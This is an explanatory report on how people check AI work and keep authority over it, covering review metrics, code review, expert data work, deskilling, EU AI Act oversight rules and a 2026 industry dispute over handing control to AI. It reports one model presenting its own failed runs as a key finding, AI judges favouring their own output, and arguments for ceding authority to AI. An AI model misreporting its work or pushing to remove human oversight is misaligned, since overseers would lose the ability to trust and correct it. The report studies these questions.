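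Luo and Gao score reviewers by the share of faulty conversations they flag minus the share of sound conversations they flag. Suppose 20 of 100 conversations contain a fault, and a reviewer flags 12 of those 20 and 8 of the other 80. The score is 0.6 − 0.1, or 0.5. A reviewer who never flags anything is right about 80 of the 100 conversations but scores 0.

The score also shows how much of a real improvement the company will notice. The share of conversations a reviewer flags is, on average,

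false alarm rate + score × true share of faults

If the company cuts the fault rate from 20% to 10%, this reviewer's flag rate falls from 20% to 15%, so the flags reflect only half of the improvement.

A human reviewer and the AI judge first label each sampled conversation separately. If they disagree, a stronger reviewer decides after seeing both verdicts and the judge's reasoning. Top annotators audit a sample of these decisions, and a smaller group of experts can overrule them. The same auditors scored both the human reviewers and the AI judge, so correctness was measured against other people's verdicts.

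Over four and a half months, the human reviewers' scores rose by 0.11 to 0.16. The judge improved more on all four measures but still scored lower than they did.

| What reviewers had to detect | Rise in the judge's score | Human lead at the start | Human lead at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures by the agent | +0.55 | 0.48 | 0.09 |
| Failed conversations | +0.28 | 0.46 | 0.29 |
| Fully resolved requests | +0.20 | 0.24 | 0.15 |
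| Missing business information | +0.17 | 0.35 | 0.29 |

The judge's largest gain was from a starting score of about −0.02, slightly worse than chance, although the company had been using it for more than a year. Tests of its separate parts had looked acceptable, and the people working alongside it had been making up for its mistakes.

Both sides' scores then stayed mostly flat for ten weeks, though the judge lost about two fifths of its gain on missing business information. After that, the reviewers' labels always matched the auditors'. Luo and Gao call the human score at that point unmeasurable rather than perfect. The audit can't reveal a mistake that reviewers and auditors share.

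People and the judge together did better than either alone, which did not happen in most of the experiments with crowd workers. On whether one agent had completed its task, the judge was right 75.6% of the time, people 67.9%, and the combination 82.1%. For a second agent, people and the judge were each right 75.0% of the time, and the combination 81.7%. Luo and Gao report no significance tests, and some of the gain may come from sending disagreements to a stronger reviewer, so two people with a stronger third reviewer might have done as well.

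These judgments are also easier to measure than an editor's, because the reviewers can check written guidelines and documents. The company tested its reviewers every two weeks on conversations with agreed answers, and reassigned reviewers more than 70 times as a result.

### AI work graded by Epoch's staff

Staff at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, used the standards they apply to human colleagues to grade AI models on tasks from their own jobs, such as designing graphics and planning research. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that the best models in October met 65% of the criteria on average, and that Epoch would have rejected or sent back the work on every task if a person had submitted it.

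The models did worse on tasks that involve judgment than on clearly defined ones. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set an output limit so low that 22% of runs could not return an answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models, including the two newer ones in the title, met Epoch's standard for employees. An AI judge might have been more lenient than the staff were, because AI models can favour their own output. A study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, described in Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026), found that more capable models were no less biased towards their own work and were sometimes more biased.

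Epoch's staff applied a standard they had set themselves, and part of that standard is house style. They preferred a colleague's clean, simple chart to a crowded one from Claude Fable 5.1, but another organisation might have wanted the extra detail. Misreading the experiment, however, was a mistake regardless of house style.

The staff are also running out of some things to grade. They dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on its first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

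AI does better at criticising other people's work. *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a Harvard working paper that compared AI reviews of unpublished research papers with reviews by well-paid experts. Both an AI judge and former journal editors preferred the AI's reviews in the large majority of cases. The AI judge may have been biased towards AI writing, but bias is less likely to explain the editors' preference. However, the editors were choosing the more useful feedback, not deciding whether a journal should publish the paper.

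### Code that passes its tests

Automatic checks should leave people with less to do in software than in any other field. For *Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (2025), the evaluation group METR had Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 tasks from open-source projects. Its code passed the projects' own tests on 38% of the tasks, but on inspection none of it was ready to use. Common faults included missing documentation, too few new tests and poor code quality.

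METR then asked people who maintain such projects to review AI-written changes that had passed a popular benchmark's tests. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), it reports that they would have turned down about half. That figure is adjusted for the maintainers' inconsistency, since they also turned down about a third of the human-written changes that the projects had accepted. The AI models in both studies are now old, and newer ones write better code. The studies still show that tests can miss much of what maintainers care about, and that maintainers' verdicts are inconsistent.

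Companies may not have enough people to apply that standard. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer told them in June 2025 to double their output with AI. Output was measured in pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code that colleagues can review before they are added. Output per developer doubled by April 2026. The total number of pull requests reached 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times.

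| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | About 39% | About 21% |
| An automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

Before the rise, about 11% of pull requests had no human review. Afterward, there were 3.1 times as many pull requests, and about 32% had no human review. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved roughly twice as many without comment as before.

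The company found no sudden harm. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow AI-written code with a bug fix than with a new feature. Much of the lost human review may have been catching little. He and colleagues are more cautious, because their measures miss many defects, outages, and code that will be hard to maintain. The company may also have used AI for safer changes. People review code partly to catch rare, serious faults, and ten months at one company may be too short for those to appear.

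*The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites data on 1,255 teams from Faros AI, which sells software for tracking developers' work. Teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more pull requests, and reviews took 91% longer. Bug counts rose by 9%, much less than the volume of code did.

According to *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), some developers regard human review as the bottleneck that keeps AI from delivering its promised gains, while others think people must stay accountable at every step. The software company StrongDM instructs its AI agents that "Code must not be reviewed by humans." A middle position would keep human review for selected concerns, but somebody would have to know in advance which changes are dangerous. The confidence-based routers in the earlier experiments were poor at a similar task.

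### The market for expert verdicts

While employers cut back on human review, AI developers are paying for human judgments. In 2022 OpenAI used about 40 contractors, chosen by a screening test rather than by profession, to write and compare answers for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI also had 262 physicians write the rubrics for HealthBench, the set of health conversations described earlier. Mercor, a company that recruits professionals for this kind of work, said in October 2025 that it paid them more than $85 an hour on average.

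AI testing is also moving towards specialists. For *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) worked with 14 specialised data companies to produce 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, law and quantitative trading. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* estimates that GDPval, OpenAI's test of realistic job tasks, took hundreds of experts and probably millions of dollars to build. Models overtook the human results soon after GDPval's release.

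These prices show that specialists' verdicts are now worth money to AI developers, but not that specialists judge better than an AI would. A lawyer charges a lawyer's rate because other clients would pay it, even if the verdicts improve a model only slightly. Developers also need some human verdicts because a test marked by the model being tested would prove little.

Catalini and colleagues' Codifier's Curse is the idea that experts' verdicts help to train their replacements. If this happens, specialists will keep their income only as long as new kinds of difficult case keep arriving. The move away from general workers fits this account because models may already have learned most of what those workers could teach. But developers could also be hiring specialists because they now sell to law firms and hospitals. Better evidence of a lasting human advantage would be developers still paying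 for a particular kind of verdict after training on many examples of it.

### How checkers learn

Specialists who grade AI output today learned their trade partly by doing junior work that AI can now do. Catalini and colleagues call the loss of that training ground the Missing Junior Loop. In their model, a person's experience, S, changes at the rate

δ × E^γ × (P + σQ)^(1−γ) − d × S

where E is time spent in education, P is time spent on routine work, and Q is time spent practising in simulations. The fraction σ is how much an hour of simulation teaches compared with an hour of real work. γ is the importance of theory relative to practice, δ is the speed of learning, and d is the rate at which skill fades.

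If γ is 0.2, people learn the job mostly by doing it. If automation then removes three quarters of the routine work and nobody uses simulations, experience eventually settles at 0.25^0.8, or about a third of its former level. Making up the loss with schooling is impractical, because it would take 4⁴, or 256, times as much schooling to restore the old level. Simulations are more promising, since two hours of simulation replace each lost hour of work if σ is 0.5.

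Catalini and colleagues hope that AI can create simulations that teach faster than real jobs. This is plausible for a trainee looking for bugs planted in a program, since the simulator can check the trainee's answers against a record of where the bugs are. But a trainee editor who picks the wrong draft needs someone to say so. If a model trained on earlier editors supplies the correction, the trainee learns those editors' mistakes too. Catalini and colleagues also stress that juniors learn by working beside experts and seeing which details the experts ignore.

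*Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) models how novices learn by working with experts. Novices do routine tasks for low pay and pick up the skills of the best expert they work with, unless they have a better idea of their own. An expert who buys a machine instead of hiring a novice saves a wage, but the novice loses the chance to learn. Novices have no savings to pay for a place, so experts automate more than is good for society. If machines are cheap enough, tacit knowledge can erode until growth stops.

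Ide estimates the growth lost each year, in percentage points, as

100 × (1 + g) × [1 − (1 − a·x^(1/θ))^(θ/T)]

Here g is normal growth of 2%, a is the share of entry-level tasks that machines take over, and x is the share of growth that comes from passing on tacit knowledge, which Ide puts at 65%. θ, set at 0.5, describes how widely experts differ in skill, and T is the 20 years people spend at each career stage. Automating 5% of entry-level tasks lowers growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year, and automating 30% lowers it by about 0.35. At 30%, the slower growth cancels out a one-time productivity gain of 7% from AI within 20 years, and by 2100 output is about 14% lower than it would have been without AI.

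Ide says the calculation is not a forecast. It leaves out new ideas that AI helps to produce, and it assumes that every entry-level task teaches something. If firms created new junior roles after 20 years, growth would recover, but the economy would be left with less tacit knowledge. AI assistants could help experts who had learned too little as novices, but they could also give novices less reason to learn. For oversight, the doubtful assumption is that doing routine work teaches people to judge it. The stock clerks who went on counting and weighing after computers took over their inspections presumably learned little about inspecting.

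### Fewer beginners

Ide cites a 2025 study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, which found that employment among early-career workers in the US occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by about 13%, while employment among older workers in those occupations held steady or rose. Lichtinger and Maasoum found a similar pattern.

Other causes could have contributed. Technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and cut back when interest rates rose, and many firms that want to shrink start by not replacing juniors. The steady employment of older workers is evidence against a general slump in those occupations, but a hiring freeze could produce the same pattern. The Danish data described earlier showed effects below 1%. Even a real fall in junior jobs would take years to produce a shortage of experienced checkers, and by then employers might need fewer of them.

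Evidence on what juniors learn is more direct, though it covers fewer trades. Ide cites Matthew Beane's finding that the practical skills of junior staff declined after hospitals adopted surgical robots and banks adopted automated financial tools. With a robot, a senior surgeon can do alone much of the work in an operation that used to require a trainee's help.

The same could happen in code review. He and colleagues note that developers review code to pass on knowledge as well as to find defects, so a company that replaces written comments with silent approvals loses some of that teaching. They cite research finding that experienced developers were much better than others at checking AI output and that access to AI widened the gap.

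### Experts who stop practising

Experienced people may also lose skill once AI helps them. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four centres in Poland who were looking for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. The centres introduced an AI system that marks suspicious spots on the video, but the doctors still did some examinations without it.

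In the three months before the doctors started using the AI, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without AI. The researchers suggest that the doctors had come to rely on the AI's prompts and become less attentive without them.

Other things besides the use of AI changed between the two periods the study compared. The centres performed nearly twice as many colonoscopies in the second period, so the doctors may have been more tired or hurried. With AI, they found adenomas in about 25% of patients, which was also below the earlier rate without it. Lost skill can't easily explain that, because randomised trials have generally found that AI raises detection. A heavier workload or a different mix of patients could lower detection both with and without AI. The doctors had each done more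 than 2,000 colonoscopies, so three months is a short time for them to lose much skill, though their attention may lapse faster.

A hospital can watch for either problem by having doctors do some examinations without AI and tracking how many adenomas they find, because a laboratory can confirm which growths were adenomas. Publishers have no comparable measure of their editors' performance.

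## Judgments where people set the standard

A laboratory test can show that a doctor missed a growth, but not that a patient was wrong to prefer a shorter life with fewer side effects from treatment. On questions like the patient's, human judgment is part of what makes an answer right, so people might keep making these judgments even after AI has become better at everything a laboratory can check.

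### Reasons that do not depend on accuracy

The right answer may depend on what a person prefers. A doctor knows more than the patient about two treatments, but the right choice between them depends on how much the patient minds nausea and wants the extra months of life. This is close to what Agrawal and colleagues call judgment, which is working out what each outcome is worth.

People may also hold the authority to decide. An opinion poll that predicted every vote correctly would still not elect anyone, because only the voters have that power. In *Redrawing the AI Map*, Hydari and Muzaffar (2026) describe how a firm may let an outside AI service extract figures from documents but keep control of the audit sign-off, because somebody has to defend the accounts afterwards. In their view, if nobody can defend an output, even excellent quality does not make it a commercial substitute for adequate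 output that somebody can defend.

Finally, people may value a human decision for its own sake. A defendant may want to explain himself to someone who knows what losing a year of freedom means, even if a program would pass the same sentence. *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* (2025) lists dignity among the values that human oversight can promote, and notes that people are more likely to trust an AI system if they are told a person is involved. That trust is weak evidence that people value human decisions for their own sake, because they may expect the person to catch mistakes. Researchers could test this by telling participants that the person doesn't make the decisions more accurate, then asking again how much they trust the system.

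If an AI could predict the patient's choice perfectly, nobody would need to ask the patient in order to learn it. The patient would still have the right to choose, and might still want to.

### Predicting a person's answer

A patient who picks a treatment at the end of a ten-minute appointment might choose differently after a week's thought. If a model had detailed information about the patient, its prediction could be closer to that later choice than the hurried one was. The prediction would then arguably represent the patient's wishes better than the consent form the patient signed.

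*Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) measured part of this. An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 Americans for about two hours each. The researchers then gave each transcript to a language model and had it predict that person's survey answers. The model matched about 69% of people's answers. When the same people retook the survey two weeks later, they matched about 81% of their own earlier answers. The study's best-known figure, 85%, is the model's 69% divided by that 81%.

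A model can match a person's answers more often than those answers match each other. Suppose someone has a settled view on a yes-or-no question but gives the opposite answer at random one time in ten. Two of their answers to that question will agree with probability 0.9² + 0.1², or 82%, while a model that always gave the settled view would match 90% of them. Goldberg's models beat the psychologists they imitated in much the same way. The models in the 2024 study fell well short of this, so asking the person again would have been a better guide.

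A model can also match many of a person's answers with little information about that person. In *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins*, Peng, Toubia and colleagues (2025) built models of individuals from long questionnaires and compared them with the same people in 19 new studies. The models were about 75% accurate, but so were models given only a person's demographic details. The correlation between people's answers and their models' answers was only about 0.2. Many people give similar answers, so a model can score well by predicting the typical one, but the right to choose matters most to patients who are not typical. Newer models may do better. Other people are not always a good substitute either. Shi and colleagues' raters did worse than chance at guessing which reply a user had preferred.

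Neither study tested considered verdicts. To do that, researchers would have to record a person's quick answer, give the person time and information, and see whether the model's prediction or the quick answer was closer to the final one. They would also have to decide how much time and which information to give, and there is no neutral way to choose. If a persuasive AI supplied the information, it might lead the person to the verdict it had predicted.

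People already rate AI's moral advice highly. In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025) asked Americans to rate advice on 50 dilemmas from "The Ethicist", the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah's *New York Times* column. Participants rated GPT-4o's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's. These ratings measure approval, which Wen and colleagues found can rise without a gain in correctness. The raters also didn't have to live with the results, so the study can't show whether the advice suited the people who had asked for it.

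### Why predictions need new verdicts

Even a good model of someone's preferences goes out of date. Suppose it predicts a person's yes-or-no verdicts with 90% accuracy, and each verdict has a 10% chance of reversing every year. Without new data, the model's accuracy falls to 82% after one year and 63% after five.

People may not yet have a view about a new case. Parents who have never heard of a genetic test may not form one until they have talked it over, and until then a model can only extrapolate from their other opinions. An AI's choices can also change what people want. If a magazine's AI picks only funny drafts, the readers who stay may come to expect jokes. The AI's predictions of what readers want would then look more accurate because the readership had changed.

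Predicting people's judgments therefore still requires asking people, but it may not require asking many. Fresh human verdicts on a random sample of 1,000 decisions are enough to estimate an AI's rate of agreement with people to within about three percentage points, whether the AI makes ten thousand decisions or ten billion. Because people are the source of preferences, there is good reason to consult them regularly, but requiring a person to approve every decision needs a separate argument about authority.

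### What EU law asks of overseers

The EU's AI Act gives people authority over AI systems that it classes as high-risk, such as software for screening job applicants. The European Commission's *Article 14* contains the current text of the rule on human oversight. Companies that supply these systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

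- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override its output
- stop the system safely

Another article requires organisations that use such a system to give the job to competent, trained staff with enough authority.

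For systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces, the Act also bars anyone from acting on a match until at least two people have separately confirmed it. If each reviewer accepts 40% of false matches and their mistakes are independent, both will accept only 16%, but the second reviewer adds little if the same resemblance fools them both. The requirement does not apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law, although people can lose their freedom over a false match in those settings.

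The duties in Article 14 do not apply yet, because in May 2026 the EU postponed its rules for high-risk systems. According to the European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, revised October 2026), the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in an annex to the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that EU law already regulates. One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards, which companies can follow to be presumed compliant. By October 2026 only one had appeared, on quality management. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes more cosmetic than real and says the EU had only bought time.

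### Green's objection and the replies

Ben Green, who studies algorithms and public policy, thinks rules like these can do harm. For *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Green surveyed 41 policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to do the oversight the policies expect. Adding a human reviewer may let a government adopt an unreliable algorithm that it could not defend on its merits, because the algorithm then attracts less scrutiny even though it is no better. Green would instead require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works, before the public and its representatives approve it.

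One reply is that a good law requires more than a human presence. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) distinguish between a person who acts as a gate and one who acts as a switch. A loan officer is a gate if no loan can go ahead without their approval, and a switch if the system grants loans by default and they have an hour to veto them. Many people read EU data protection law, which restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing", as requiring a gate. An officer who approves everything would satisfy that reading. Baum and Laux argue that oversight under the AI Act instead requires a person who is prepared to intervene and can do so effectively.

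This makes the law better on paper but harder to enforce. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) agrees that Article 14 requires the ability to override a system, but argues that a regulator can verify this ability no better than a client can. It cites an experiment in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance, which shows that people who are free to overrule an AI may fail to do so when it is wrong. Because the figure is a share of the errors, it doesn't show that the AI made the clinicians worse overall.

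Courts would have trouble too. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that for many decisions nobody can establish what the unbiased outcome would have been. If a recruiter accepts an AI's rejection of an applicant, nobody learns how well the applicant would have done the job. The paper also argues that the Act's division of duties between suppliers and users does not match the causes of automation bias. A supplier can put a warning on the screen, but the employer decides how many cases each person must review.

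Another possible reply to Green is that Article 14 directs oversight particularly at risks that persist after a system has met the Act's other requirements, so lawmakers did not mean a human reviewer to excuse a bad system. This partly answers the charge against the Act, but an agency could still treat the reviewer as its main defence. Green's demand for evidence seems the more useful safeguard. An agency could test its reviewers on cases with agreed answers, as Meta does, and publish how many errors they catch, but it could not test a choice between mercy and deterrence this way.

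### Responsibility without protection

Suppose a benefits officer has to approve 200 AI decisions a day. Ten are wrong, and the officer catches one. The officer is now responsible for the other nine, and nine families lose money, as they would have without an officer.

Having somebody responsible still helps. The families know where to appeal, and an agency that has to pay compensation has a reason to fix the system. But this helps only after the harm is done, and only if the family discovers the mistake. It also helps less if the agency can blame the officer, who had neither the time to check the decisions nor the power to replace the system.

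Authority over values also depends on accurate facts. Suppose a minister would spend up to €100 million to protect a thousand more homes from flooding. An AI estimates the cost at €80 million, so she approves the scheme. If the true cost is €140 million, she has approved a scheme she would have rejected, even though she was not mistaken about what she wanted. Bail decisions have the same weakness. Deciding what level of risk counts as high is, according to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, a normative choice rather than an empirical one, but even a well-chosen level will put the wrong people in jail if the risk scores are wrong.

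People could also exercise authority by setting limits before a system runs and revising them after seeing the results, which Baum and Laux call anticipatory oversight. A driver can't step in during automatic emergency braking, but someone can adjust how easily it triggers. Baum and Laux think this may remain workable for AI agents that act too fast for anyone to review each step. People would make far fewer judgments than if they had to approve every action, though somebody would still have to notice when the limits were wrong.

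### The dispute of November 2026

In November 2026 the leaders of several large AI companies argued publicly about how much decision-making people should hand over to AI. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, had helped start the argument with a lecture in October. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reports Ball's claim that the industry has largely accepted a future in which AI increasingly controls governments and companies. Ball said that people in the industry do not agree that this is good, but "share the intuition that it is inevitable". Ball urged the audience to reject that view, and later published the lecture as *The Silent Consensus* (2026), stating that it did not necessarily represent OpenAI's position.

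Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*).

On 25 November, Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that these remarks were aimed at a view common inside Anthropic. According to Mills's sources, some employees there think that humanity will hand authority to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. They reason that once AI can demonstrably cure diseases or prevent disasters better than any person, keeping people in control becomes irrational or even unethical. They compare this to self-driving cars, which they say people should use once statistics show that they are safer. Anthropic's spokesperson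 replied that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has often argued for human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

Mills also quoted earlier remarks by Amodei, who said in February of "life-critical, safety-critical cases" that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. But Amodei also said there would be "many cases where we do want to stay in charge", even if people make worse decisions.

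Amodei answered the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He said that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes, and compared the question to old arguments about autocracy, where efficient decisions do not justify giving up self-determination. *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea" but had a "mixed" view of letting it complete whole tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control without building anything different, and Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, supported him on that point. Axios, which had published Mills's article, stood by it.

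On governance, the executives' stated positions are close, and much of the remaining argument is about whether to believe them. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks it reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing that he supports a handover, and says that other Anthropic leaders have been more explicit. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, finds the denial consistent with Amodei's public record, but argues that no AI company has a workable plan for keeping people in charge of superintelligent AI, and that not building it is the only alternative he knows of that isn't at least as bad. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, quotes an employee of a large AI company with a similar view, who did not want AI to rule over people but could not see where else superintelligence would lead.

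The comparison with self-driving cars is persuasive where people already agree on the goal and can count the results. Almost everyone wants fewer crashes, and crash statistics can show which driver is safer. But those statistics don't determine how much road space a city should give to cars. Amodei's distinction between tasks and governance allows for this, but some tasks include policy decisions. An AI that writes a benefits system from start to finish has to decide what happens to claimants whose circumstances the law doesn't address, and officials may never learn that it made a choice.

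AI development is a hard case for the distinction. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) reports that Amodei does not expect it to be safe for Claude to build successive frontier models fully autonomously, but that he did not say where the limit should be. Anthropic had told investors that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September. People at the company can still refuse any of these, but they need a way to tell which ones to refuse.
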